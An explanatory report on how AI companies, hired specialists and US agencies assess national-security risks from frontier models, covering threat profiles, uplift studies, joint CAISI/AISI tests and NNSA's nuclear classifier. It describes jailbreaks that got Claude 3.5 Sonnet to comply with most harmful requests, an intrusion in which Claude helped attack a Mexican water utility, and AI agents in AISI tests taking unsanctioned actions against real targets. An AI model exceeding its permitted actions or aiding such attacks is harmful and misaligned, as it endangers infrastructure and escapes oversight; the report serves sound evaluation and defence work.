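# How AI companies work with outside experts and US government agencies to assess national-security threats

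## Who holds what a threat assessment needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People use these models to write software, summarise papers and plan experiments, and some of the same abilities could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Before releasing a model, companies such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes GPT, therefore carry out a threat assessment, in which they try to judge who could cause what harm with the model, how likely that harm is, and what would prevent it.

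An AI company can do much of a threat assessment alone. But few of its staff know how a pathogen behaves in a laboratory or how a foreign intelligence service picks its targets, and outsiders have reason to doubt a company's assessment of its own product. In the United States, companies have turned to outside specialists (biologists, chemists, professional hackers) and to government agencies, some of which hold classified information that only people with a security clearance may see.

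*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second public draft of voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the method in detail. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, and the draft comes from its AI testing centre. The centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "CAISI" refers to the centre under all three names here.

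### What counts as a threat

National-security threats include cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such help can range from planning an experiment to explaining how to spread an agent over a city. Misuse by foreign states overlaps with both threats, since a state may want a model for espionage, sabotage or a weapons programme, but it needs separate treatment because a state has money, staff and patience that a lone criminal lacks. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* also lists critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities in the scope of the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convened.

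AI agents that act outside their instructions can threaten security without anyone intending harm. These systems work through tasks over many steps, often with little supervision. In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, tested seven models on simulated networks in 122 runs. Two of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, some against real people and organisations, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI knew of no real-world harm. NIST's guidelines cover only deliberate misuse, not accidental harm, so a company that does only what they recommend will not have assessed this threat.

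### The steps of an assessment

The work starts with a description of the attacker, which NIST calls a threat profile. It covers who might misuse the model, what tasks that person would have to complete to cause harm, which of those tasks a model could help with, and how the harm would come about. For hackers, NIST suggests grouping by motive and skill, so that a gang with off-the-shelf tools and a state service that exploits unknown software flaws get separate profiles. The company contributes its usage records, which show what people have tried with earlier models, but these are hard to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that a company may not be able to tell a nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb. Specialists can lay out the tasks and identify the one where most people fail. An intelligence agency may be the only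 one that knows which groups are trying and where they are stuck, but it cannot see the chats. Anthropic ran into this problem when it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, because the agency had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect user data.

The next step is to test what the model can do. Tests run by people outside the company before the model's public release are called pre-deployment evaluations. NIST advises starting with quick automated tests, then using slower and more exact ones if the first results are worrying or inconclusive. Testers should also try to draw out the model's full abilities with better prompts, extra software or further training, because a determined attacker would. The company has a large advantage here because it has versions of the model without safeguards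 and the engineers who know how to get the most out of them. A tester who sees only the public version may measure how often the model refuses and learn little about what it can do.

Specialists supply the questions for these assessments. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a chemistry test that the data company Scale AI worked on with CAISI. Experts chose its 600 questions, and Scale keeps them private because a model trained on them would score well whether or not it knew the chemistry. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time. The best scored near 67%.

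Government agencies can write tests that companies can't, because they have information that companies aren't allowed to see. Under a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, helps build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold and count as covered frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it in secret, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Agencies are also limited by funding. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader or current stream of published research, according to the Associated Press'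 *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (November 2026).

To judge whether a model with a high score poses a threat, an assessor has to measure uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means available. The direct way to measure it is an experiment with people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had access to several models with novices who had none, and compared both groups with human experts and with the models working alone. Without the second group of novices, nobody could tell whether the first group owed their answers to the models or would have found them anyway. The tasks were done on a computer ("in silico"), so the result is evidence about planning and analysis, and much weaker evidence about whether a novice could grow a virus.

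For cyberattacks, NIST offers some arithmetic. A model can raise the total harm by letting each attacker try more often (automation), by making each attempt likelier to succeed (attainment), or by bringing in people who could not attack at all before (accessibility). Suppose an operation takes ten hours and the model takes over two of them. The attacker now needs eight, and can fit in 10/8 = 1.25 times as many attacks. If the harm rises in step, then

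misuse risk = 1.25 × baseline − baseline = 0.25 × baseline.

NIST warns that the real relation is unlikely to be this simple, since each extra target may be harder to break into than the last. The whole estimate also depends on the baseline, which the company has no special knowledge of. Security firms and insurers can estimate the cost of ordinary cybercrime, but the agencies have to assess what a hostile state's hackers can already do.

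Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help: trained refusals, account bans, and classifiers, which are programs that label conversations as concerning or benign. The usual way to test them is red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help or behaviour out of the model so that the company can correct it. NIST wants red teams to have relevant skill, independence from the developer and no incentive to fail, and it wants the company to compare their time and resources with a real attacker's. If the attacker has more, the company should make the testers' task easier, for instance by splitting it into parts or giving them fuller access. The company should also consider waiving its terms of service for the testers, because their work would otherwise violate them.

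These tests matter because a model that refuses a request will often comply when someone rewords it. The DualChem results point to a separate weakness. FedScoop reports that models often answered questions even when they had recognised them as potentially dangerous. A company's engineers can fix such faults but may be slow to look for them. Outsiders are better placed to look, but in nuclear matters both groups may be unable to tell which answers are dangerous. NNSA could tell, and it gave Anthropic indicators that the company could turn into a classifier.

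The company decides whether to release a model. Specialists can advise against release but cannot stop it. Under the June 2026 order, developers can show a covered frontier model to the government for up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners, organisations that receive early access usually to strengthen their own defences. According to the White House text, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit. NIST suggests a margin of safety between the risk estimated before release and the risk the model may pose in use, because attackers keep learning after testing ends. The margin should be wider where the harm would be worse or the estimate is less certain. A company that lets the public download the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, needs to be the most certain because it cannot take them back.

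After release, the company can scan its own traffic automatically and have staff read what the scan flags. It cannot see what a banned user does next on a rival's service, or arrest anybody. Agencies can investigate and prosecute, and the June 2026 order directs the Attorney General to give priority to pursuing people who use AI to break into computers. Outside researchers find flaws that the company and agencies miss, provided the company promises not to sue them or close their accounts. All these findings are used to update the threat profiles, and testing soon has to start again because models improve quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat that trend.

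### Contracts, agreements and duties

Paid contracts, voluntary agreements and legal duties connect the parties. Under a contract, a company pays specialists for their findings and decides what they may see. This can give testers deep access quickly, but the company chooses the testers, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests and on firms the companies select. A voluntary agreement commits only those who join. Examples are CAISI's research partnership with Scale and the testing framework under the June 2026 order. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had finalised the framework by early August. A legal duty, such as the criminal ban on computer intrusion, applies whether or not anyone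 agrees to it. The NSA's benchmark does not fit neatly into any of these categories. A developer may decline to hand over its model, but it cannot opt out of the assessment, and the agency need not tell it the result, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out.

### An invented example: the water utility

Suppose a company is about to release a model and wants to know whether it could help someone attack a town's water supply. In this hypothetical threat profile, the attacker is a criminal gang with ordinary hacking skills and no knowledge of pumps. The gang must get into the utility's office network, find and cross the link to the control systems (known as operational technology), and change something that harms people before an operator notices.

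| Part of the question | Who can answer it | Where the assessment fails without them |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model, with safeguards off, find a way from the office network to the controls? | The company, with hired security testers | The test measures refusals instead of ability |
| What happens to the water if someone changes a setting? | Engineers who run or defend such plants | Testers treat any login as a disaster, or miss the one setting that matters |
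| Who wants to do this, and what can they do already? | The NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend critical infrastructure | There is no baseline, so the uplift is a guess |
| Do the safeguards stop the gang and still help the utility's own staff? | An outside red team, with people from utilities | The model helps attackers, or defenders lose a tool they need |
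| Is anyone trying it now? | The company for its own users, agencies for everyone else | An attacker who switches to another service drops out of sight |

Even the part of an assessment that looks purely technical can go wrong. AISI tests models on "Cooling Tower", a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it in an early evaluation, though AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks. In later testing the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A company that had relied on the early result would have released the model in the false belief that it could not carry out the attack. The three successes in simulation also do not show whether operators at a real plant would have stepped in.

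In a real case from January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a larger campaign against Mexican government bodies. Analysts at the industrial-security firm Dragos studied more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and build the tools, and GPT models to process the stolen data. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program using publicly known techniques. It also identified a server linking the office network to the control systems as a valuable target and tried a long list of likely passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

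Dragos saw no new industrial hacking techniques. Claude helped the attacker by cutting work that used to take days or weeks to hours, and by recognising what the server was. A test limited to whether the model could invent a new attack on pumps would have shown nothing worrying. The invented profile is also flawed, because it starts from a gang that wants to harm a water supply, whereas the real attacker had shown no interest in control systems until Claude found one.

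Neither AI company had a full record of the attack, because the attacker had split the work between them. A third firm, Gambit Security, recovered the files in late February and asked Dragos for help with the water utility. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the water sector's information-sharing body, appeared on 7 May, the day after Dragos published and more than three months after the break-in.

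## 2022 to 2024: hired specialists, then government testers

### Experts for hire

In August 2022, seven months before it released GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack the model. It assumed it could hire whatever expertise it lacked. More than 50 people eventually got early access, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, international security and law. Working mostly by hand, they tried to draw dangerous or false answers out of the model and described what happened.

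The experts' work led OpenAI to change the model. For example, according to its technical report on GPT-4, the company collected extra training data after the red-teaming so that the model would more often refuse to explain how to make dangerous chemicals. Without measuring uplift, the experts also judged that GPT-4 could save an attacker time by turning up public information that was hard to find, although some of its answers were too vague or too wrong to use.

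Anthropic concentrated on one threat, biological weapons. Its July 2023 post *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. The experts learned to converse with the model, grade its answers, and jailbreak it, or get around its refusals with specially written prompts. They used a secure private interface without the monitoring and enforcement that Anthropic applied to the public, so they could ask about acquiring and designing biological weapons. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed and useful answers at an expert's level.

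The sessions left open how much a novice would gain, because an expert will recognise one excellent answer among several bad ones and a novice may not. Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* reports that the company later tried to find out by running small controlled studies of tasks related to making weapons. Novices who had its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did somewhat better than novices without one. But even the best plan from someone with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world, and the experts who red-teamed the model came to mixed conclusions.

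In September 2023 OpenAI moved from one-off recruiting to its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of specialists it could pay to work on projects as they came up. Some might work only five to ten hours a year. The network was still active at the end of 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes tests in which members of the network chatted with o1 and the older GPT-4o side by side, without knowing which was which, and rated the conversations for safety. OpenAI let them choose the topics based on their expertise.

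Secrecy limited what hired specialists could do. On the usual reading of the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. Only physicists with a clearance can know whether a model's answer matches a real design, and they aren't allowed to tell the company. Even the test questions can be sensitive, because they show which steps the government thinks are hard. Outside experts could test models more thoroughly in biology, where far more of the knowledge is published, but their findings were still dangerous to publish. Anthropic concluded that such work needs trusted partners and strong information security, which also make it hard for anyone else to check the results.

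The testers also depended on the companies that chose and paid them. A tester who hoped for more work had a reason to be tactful, and outsiders could not tell whether anyone had softened a finding.

### Promises and a reporting duty

The White House first asked AI companies for voluntary safety commitments. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised to test new models before release for biological, cyber and other risks, and to have independent experts do part of the testing. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and with one another. Eight more companies joined that September.

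The commitments to test applied only to future models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies could still pick their own experts, and the text set no penalty for breaking a promise. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation replaced them. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic made the promise of outside testing more definite by each signing an agreement with CAISI.

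On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 (Executive Office of the President, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The term covered large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards that made it refuse such requests.

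Companies had to tell the government how they were training such a model and protecting the training from intruders. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how the weights were secured, and how the model had performed in red-teaming. Until NIST published guidance on red-teaming, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication.

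Officials needed a way to decide who had to report before anyone had tested anything, and the order used computing power as a stopgap. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of large computing clusters had to report them too, if the machines had fast enough connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster exactly at that limit, running at full speed, would need

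10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days,

to train a reportable general-purpose model. In practice it would take longer, since clusters don't run at their theoretical maximum.

Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, though it is easy to count and a company can estimate it before training starts. A company that found a way to train with less computing power could stay under the limit with a model that was just as good at hacking. Companies also had to report on their tests but not hand over the model, so an official who read that a red team had found nothing could not tell whether the model was harmless or the red team lacked the skill to find the danger.

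President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That ended the reporting requirement about a year after the Commerce Department was due to impose it.

### The models reach government testers

Government testing began with companies voluntarily giving access to their models, first to Britain. In June 2024 Anthropic gave Britain's AISI the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it. AISI tested the model and shared the results with CAISI, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*.

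A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, doubted that AISI could have learned much. It inferred that the testers had only shallow access, since Anthropic had not mentioned anything better, and pointed out that Google DeepMind had let outside groups turn down or switch off safety filters. The inference was an unconfirmed guess, but the concern about shallow access is sound, because it may cause testers to miss a dangerous ability that users, who have far more time, eventually find. This concern is greater for government testers than for hired ones, because people are likely to read a government's finding as reassurance.

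In August 2024 CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements also provided for joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks, and CAISI would work with AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements stayed in effect after Executive Order 14110 ended because they depended on the companies' consent. CAISI has since renegotiated them.

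The first published results came on 19 November 2024, for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the two institutes had never before shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), now CAISI and AISI, covered four domains: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and interpretations. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release on 22 October. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also mentions a separate assessment by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do.

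A month later the institutes published their test of o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December. Their report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered three of the four domains, leaving out safeguards. CAISI had more help this time. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the NSA and CISA helped with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The institutes published both sets of results only after the models were released, about four weeks later for Sonnet and two for o1. OpenAI's own safety report on o1 mentioned the joint test but did not include its results.

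### How the institutes tested

The simplest tests were questions. Another AI model usually graded the answers, and a person then checked the grading. For harder tasks, the institutes turned the model into an agent. They wrote a program that sent the model a task, a list of tools and a record of what had happened so far. The model proposed a command, and the program ran it on an isolated virtual machine and sent back the output. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. In the hacking tests, the tools included Ghidra, a program the NSA develops for analyzing how compiled software works.

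Staff first tried the setup on practice tasks, checked the results for faults, and changed the prompts or tools before running the full set. This mattered a lot for o1, because the early version OpenAI supplied often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting its answers. The institutes added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors and ran the tests again. They made no claims about how other versions of o1 would perform, but thought that one with fewer such faults might do better.

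The hacking tests were "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. CAISI used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from public competitions. AISI used 47 puzzles, 15 public and 32 kept private, as the DualChem questions were. AISI's experts rated each puzzle's difficulty on a scale from technical non-expert, through apprentice (one to three years of professional experience), practitioner and expert, to well-resourced nation state.

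For these puzzles the institutes mainly reported how many a model solved at least once in ten attempts. Hackers can usually see whether a break-in has worked, so they can keep trying. The measure makes a large difference. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 ≈ 0.65.

AISI also tried to find the least human help Sonnet needed to solve puzzles it had failed on its own. A tester could give it a hint, such as a description of the flaw, or correct it when it got stuck. This method is closer to a real attack than an unaided run, but it takes an expert's time for every task, and AISI used it on only a few.

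### What they found

The figures below come from the o1 summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and the two technical reports. Each model's score appears beside the score of the best other model in the same report.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other model | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking puzzles (CAISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
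| Hacking, non-expert level (AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving AI models, where 100% is the best human result (CAISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. AISI had 14 apprentice-level puzzles when it tested Sonnet, so the seven-point lead there amounts to about one puzzle. Scores from the two reports also aren't comparable, even for the same model. Sonnet got 36% at that level in its own report and 46% when it served as a comparison for o1, when AISI counted 13 puzzles.

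The clearest advance was on the public hacking puzzles, where o1 solved everything that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography puzzles that none of them could. The fastest human team's time gives an idea of each puzzle's difficulty, and for those three it was 36, 42 and 65 minutes. No model solved any of the 16 puzzles that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes, the hardest of which had taken almost 25 hours.

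The experts from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of the attempts by o1 and the other models. CAISI asked them how difficult and realistic the puzzles were, and where the models' strengths would matter in real operations. This was a modest way to bring in knowledge that hired specialists lacked. The puzzles were public, so any classified knowledge the officials had could affect how they judged an attempt but not the task itself.

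In biology, CAISI compared the models with people who had doctoral-level training, using 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills. Sonnet scored well below the experts on cloning DNA, laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, and about the same on reading tables. With a programming tool that included biology software, it scored slightly above them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The tool clearly improved its scores on those questions, which suggests that earlier tests without tools had underestimated what a user could get from a model.

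CAISI asked o1 each of the 33 cloning questions 20 times and took the most common answer, which brought o1 up to the experts' level. In a second variation with o1, it removed the answer choices from some sequence questions. Scores generally fell, probably because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by elimination. But some of the answers marked wrong were very close, such as when o1 gave the length of a DNA fragment as 380 and the answer key had 379. Grading that accepts only exact answers doesn't measure how useful such a reply could be.

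AISI published no biology results for either model. CAISI's questions dealt with ordinary research, and it said it had not tested Sonnet's knowledge of biological weapons. The public therefore learned little from the government tests about biological weapons, the threat that had most worried Anthropic's hired experts.

The safeguard tests of Sonnet gave the clearest result. AISI reused, unchanged, a jailbreak it had developed for the previous version of Sonnet. On a public set of harmful requests, the new model complied 77.8% of the time on a single try, and with 97.8% of the requests at least once in five tries. The jailbreak didn't make the model noticeably less capable. Its score on a set of hard science questions went from 60.6% to 60.1%. Another simple attack, aimed at Sonnet working as an agent, raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

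CAISI got similar results with a scale from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help). Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers to harmful requests scored 1, but with each of four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5. AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes noted that researchers had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

Anthropic released Sonnet after seeing the first findings. The decision seems defensible for hacking. Sonnet's skills were mostly those of a beginner, and other models already on the market were about as good, so someone who broke its safeguards would have gained little. The case for release is weaker for biology, since the published tests didn't cover weapons.

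### What the testers would not claim

The institutes did not give an opinion in either report on whether a model was safe to release. They explicitly told readers not to take the results that way, and called them preliminary. They had tested during a "limited period" before each release, which was shorter than the six months Anthropic's hired biologists had worked, and they expected users to find better techniques later. They had also spent much less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, so an attacker willing to spend more might get more out of the same model.

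AISI said it could not establish an upper limit on o1's hacking ability. Most of its puzzles were at the two lowest skill levels, only two were at expert level, and none were at the level of a state. It considered automated tests at that level inherently difficult to build, because states use so much skill and money. It also had no automated tests of whether the model could trick people into giving up passwords, or of what it knew about critical infrastructure. The tests could show that a model was useful to a beginner, but they showed little about its usefulness to the foreign intelligence services that most concern a national-security agency.

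For biology, CAISI wanted evidence from laboratories. It said it was still uncertain how o1's biological abilities would translate into real-world risks. Multiple-choice questions are useful when a model does badly, because a model that can't answer them is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. Once a model answers them as well as an expert, only an experiment with people doing real laboratory work can show whether its answers help.

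### The TRAINS Taskforce

By the time the Sonnet results appeared, the White House had decided which agency should test for which risks. The Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), signed on 24 October, made CAISI the companies' main point of contact, put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing, and assigned nuclear risks to the Energy Department. It gave the NSA 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could make cyberattacks worse. NNSA, which began red-teaming Claude that year, also had 120 days to build up nuclear and radiological testing.

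The instructions to NNSA covered work that hired specialists could not do. NNSA's facilities had to be able to use secret weapons information and classified threat reports, and to receive companies' unreleased models securely. It had to test each model as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might make the model more dangerous. The Executive Office of the President wanted a first evaluation finished within 30 days of NNSA receiving a model. It also told the Energy Department to recommend corrections if a model risked disclosing secret nuclear information. For chemical and biological weapons, it asked only for a roadmap and a pilot project, so classified testing for those weapons was further off. Companies still did not have to provide their models for any of this work.

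On 20 November 2024 CAISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs, to coordinate this work. Its founding members, according to the Commerce Department, were the Defense Department, including its chief AI office and the NSA; the Energy Department; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and NIH. The Energy Department brought ten national laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, so the taskforce has access to experts no AI company could hire for this work.

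The taskforce's members agreed to develop new tests, assess risks and hold red-teaming exercises together, and were also to contribute specialists and equipment. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent two people, Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist who leads its work on AI literacy, and the head of its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja described the task as evaluating models before companies deploy them, to find out whether they could be used for harm. The o1 test, published four weeks after the announcement, drew on several of the same agencies, though neither institute presented it as the taskforce's work.

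The taskforce started two weeks after Trump's election. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubts about CAISI's future because Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order on AI. He repealed it, but CAISI survived under its new name and kept the taskforce. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

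### OpenAI and Los Alamos

By then, OpenAI had arranged the kind of laboratory experiment that CAISI wanted. In July 2024 it announced a plan with Los Alamos to test how GPT-4o could help people doing biology in the lab. GPT-4o could process images and speech as well as text, so someone might show it a failed experiment and ask what had gone wrong. That kind of practical help is hard to test with written questions, and it is what a novice who has read the relevant papers is most likely to lack.

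The partners planned to use harmless tasks that need some of the same skills as dangerous ones: inserting foreign genetic material into an organism, growing cells, and separating them, for example in a centrifuge. Both trained scientists and novices would take part, so the partners could see who gained most from the model. One weakness is that someone who learns to grow harmless cells with a model's help may still fail with a dangerous pathogen. But the design measures what people manage to do in a laboratory, which neither the expert sessions of 2023 nor the joint tests of 2024 had done.

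Los Alamos had already agreed to help assess OpenAI's models. In January 2025 the two also agreed that OpenAI would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, where scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia could use it for research.

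## 2025: turning classified knowledge into safeguards

### Tests that a company cannot write

OpenAI and Los Alamos could plan their experiment around harmless cells because growing them takes much the same skill as growing dangerous ones. Nuclear weapons have no such harmless substitute because the knowledge of how to design one is itself secret. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?*, a blog post on the Atomic Energy Act, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work, and distributing it became illegal. A language model is trained on far more text than Phillips had read, and might in principle combine public facts into something equally restricted without the user or the company realising it.

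A company that wants to test for this can't choose the right questions or judge the answers, because the secrecy that hampered its hired specialists covers both. Even a cleared physicist who said only that part of an answer was wrong would help someone narrow down what is right.

### A year of red-teaming in secret

NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, six months before the White House memorandum required it to build up such testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and the agency's experts tested it in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in such an environment. There, the experts could ask questions too sensitive to type into the public version of Claude.

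The pilot moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the testing was sensitive, although it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. The public therefore doesn't know whether any of Claude's answers to the testers contained information that a weapon designer could use.

### From a secret to a list

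After about a year, NNSA and Anthropic began building a safeguard together. The main account of how they did it is Anthropic's August 2025 announcement.

NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators that distinguish potentially concerning conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic, whose staff then used the indicators to build a classifier that could label conversations in real time.

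The partners still had to test the classifier. Having NNSA check its labels on real conversations would have exposed users' data, and NNSA could not give Anthropic classified material to check the labels against. So NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and the two repeated the process.

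| | NNSA | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the other side | Risk indicators, example prompts, verdicts on the labels | Claude models to test in a secure environment, synthetic prompts, the classifier's results |
| Kept back | Classified information | Users' conversations |

When checking labels, an official who knows the secret can mark one as wrong without fully explaining why, and the engineers can use the correction to improve the classifier without learning the secret. However, NNSA could only put on the list what it was willing to let uncleared people read. If the only sign of danger in a conversation is a detail whose importance is secret, the classifier has presumably never been trained to recognize it.

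### What Anthropic reported

In the preliminary test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the nuclear-weapons queries, missed the other 5.2%, and flagged none of the benign queries. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which headlines reported as "96% accuracy". Axios at first mistakenly described the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had labelled harmful, then corrected its story.

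The published percentages are enough to work out roughly what was in the test. Let *p* be the share of prompts that were concerning. The classifier got 94.8% of those right and all of the others, so

0.948*p* + (1 − *p*) = 0.962, which gives *p* = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73.

Nearly three-quarters of the 300 prompts, or about 220, were therefore concerning, and the classifier missed about 11 of them. Only about 80 were benign. The accuracy figure depends on this mixture, which is very different from that of real conversations. If only one conversation in 100,000 were concerning, a program that labelled everything benign would be 99.999% accurate but miss every concerning conversation.

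Anthropic had already begun using the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It reported that real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones but that the classifier still performed well. For example, the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from members of Anthropic's own red team, who didn't know it was running. But when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it wrongly flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had more context and identified these conversations as harmless.

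The red team's prompts are only modest evidence. They were unplanned, which makes them a better test than one the engineers had prepared for, but the red team meant them to look alarming, while someone seeking help with a weapon would try to look harmless. The false alarms show that the classifier's perfect score on benign prompts did not carry over to real use. Anthropic did not publish how many conversations the classifier had flagged or what share of the flags were correct.

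### Why rare threats produce false alarms

That share could be very low even for a good classifier. The figures in this example are assumptions, not Anthropic's data. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 is concerning, that the classifier catches 95% of those, and that it wrongly flags 1% of all the others. Out of 10 million conversations, 100 are concerning. The classifier flags 95 of them and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations, or 99,999. The share of flags that are real is

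95 ÷ (95 + 99,999) ≈ 0.00095,

or about one in a thousand. At a minute each, a person would need nearly 1,700 hours to read all the flagged conversations, and would find 95 that mattered.

A false-alarm rate of 1% across all traffic is probably too pessimistic, because a nuclear classifier has little reason to flag a recipe or a request to fix some code. Suppose only 1 conversation in 1,000 touches on nuclear matters, and all the false alarms come from those. Of the 10,000 nuclear conversations, 9,900 are harmless, and the classifier wrongly flags 99 of them. About half of the flags are then real, and a small team could read them all. The workload depends almost entirely on how often the classifier wrongly flags ordinary users, so an outsider would want that figure from Anthropic most.

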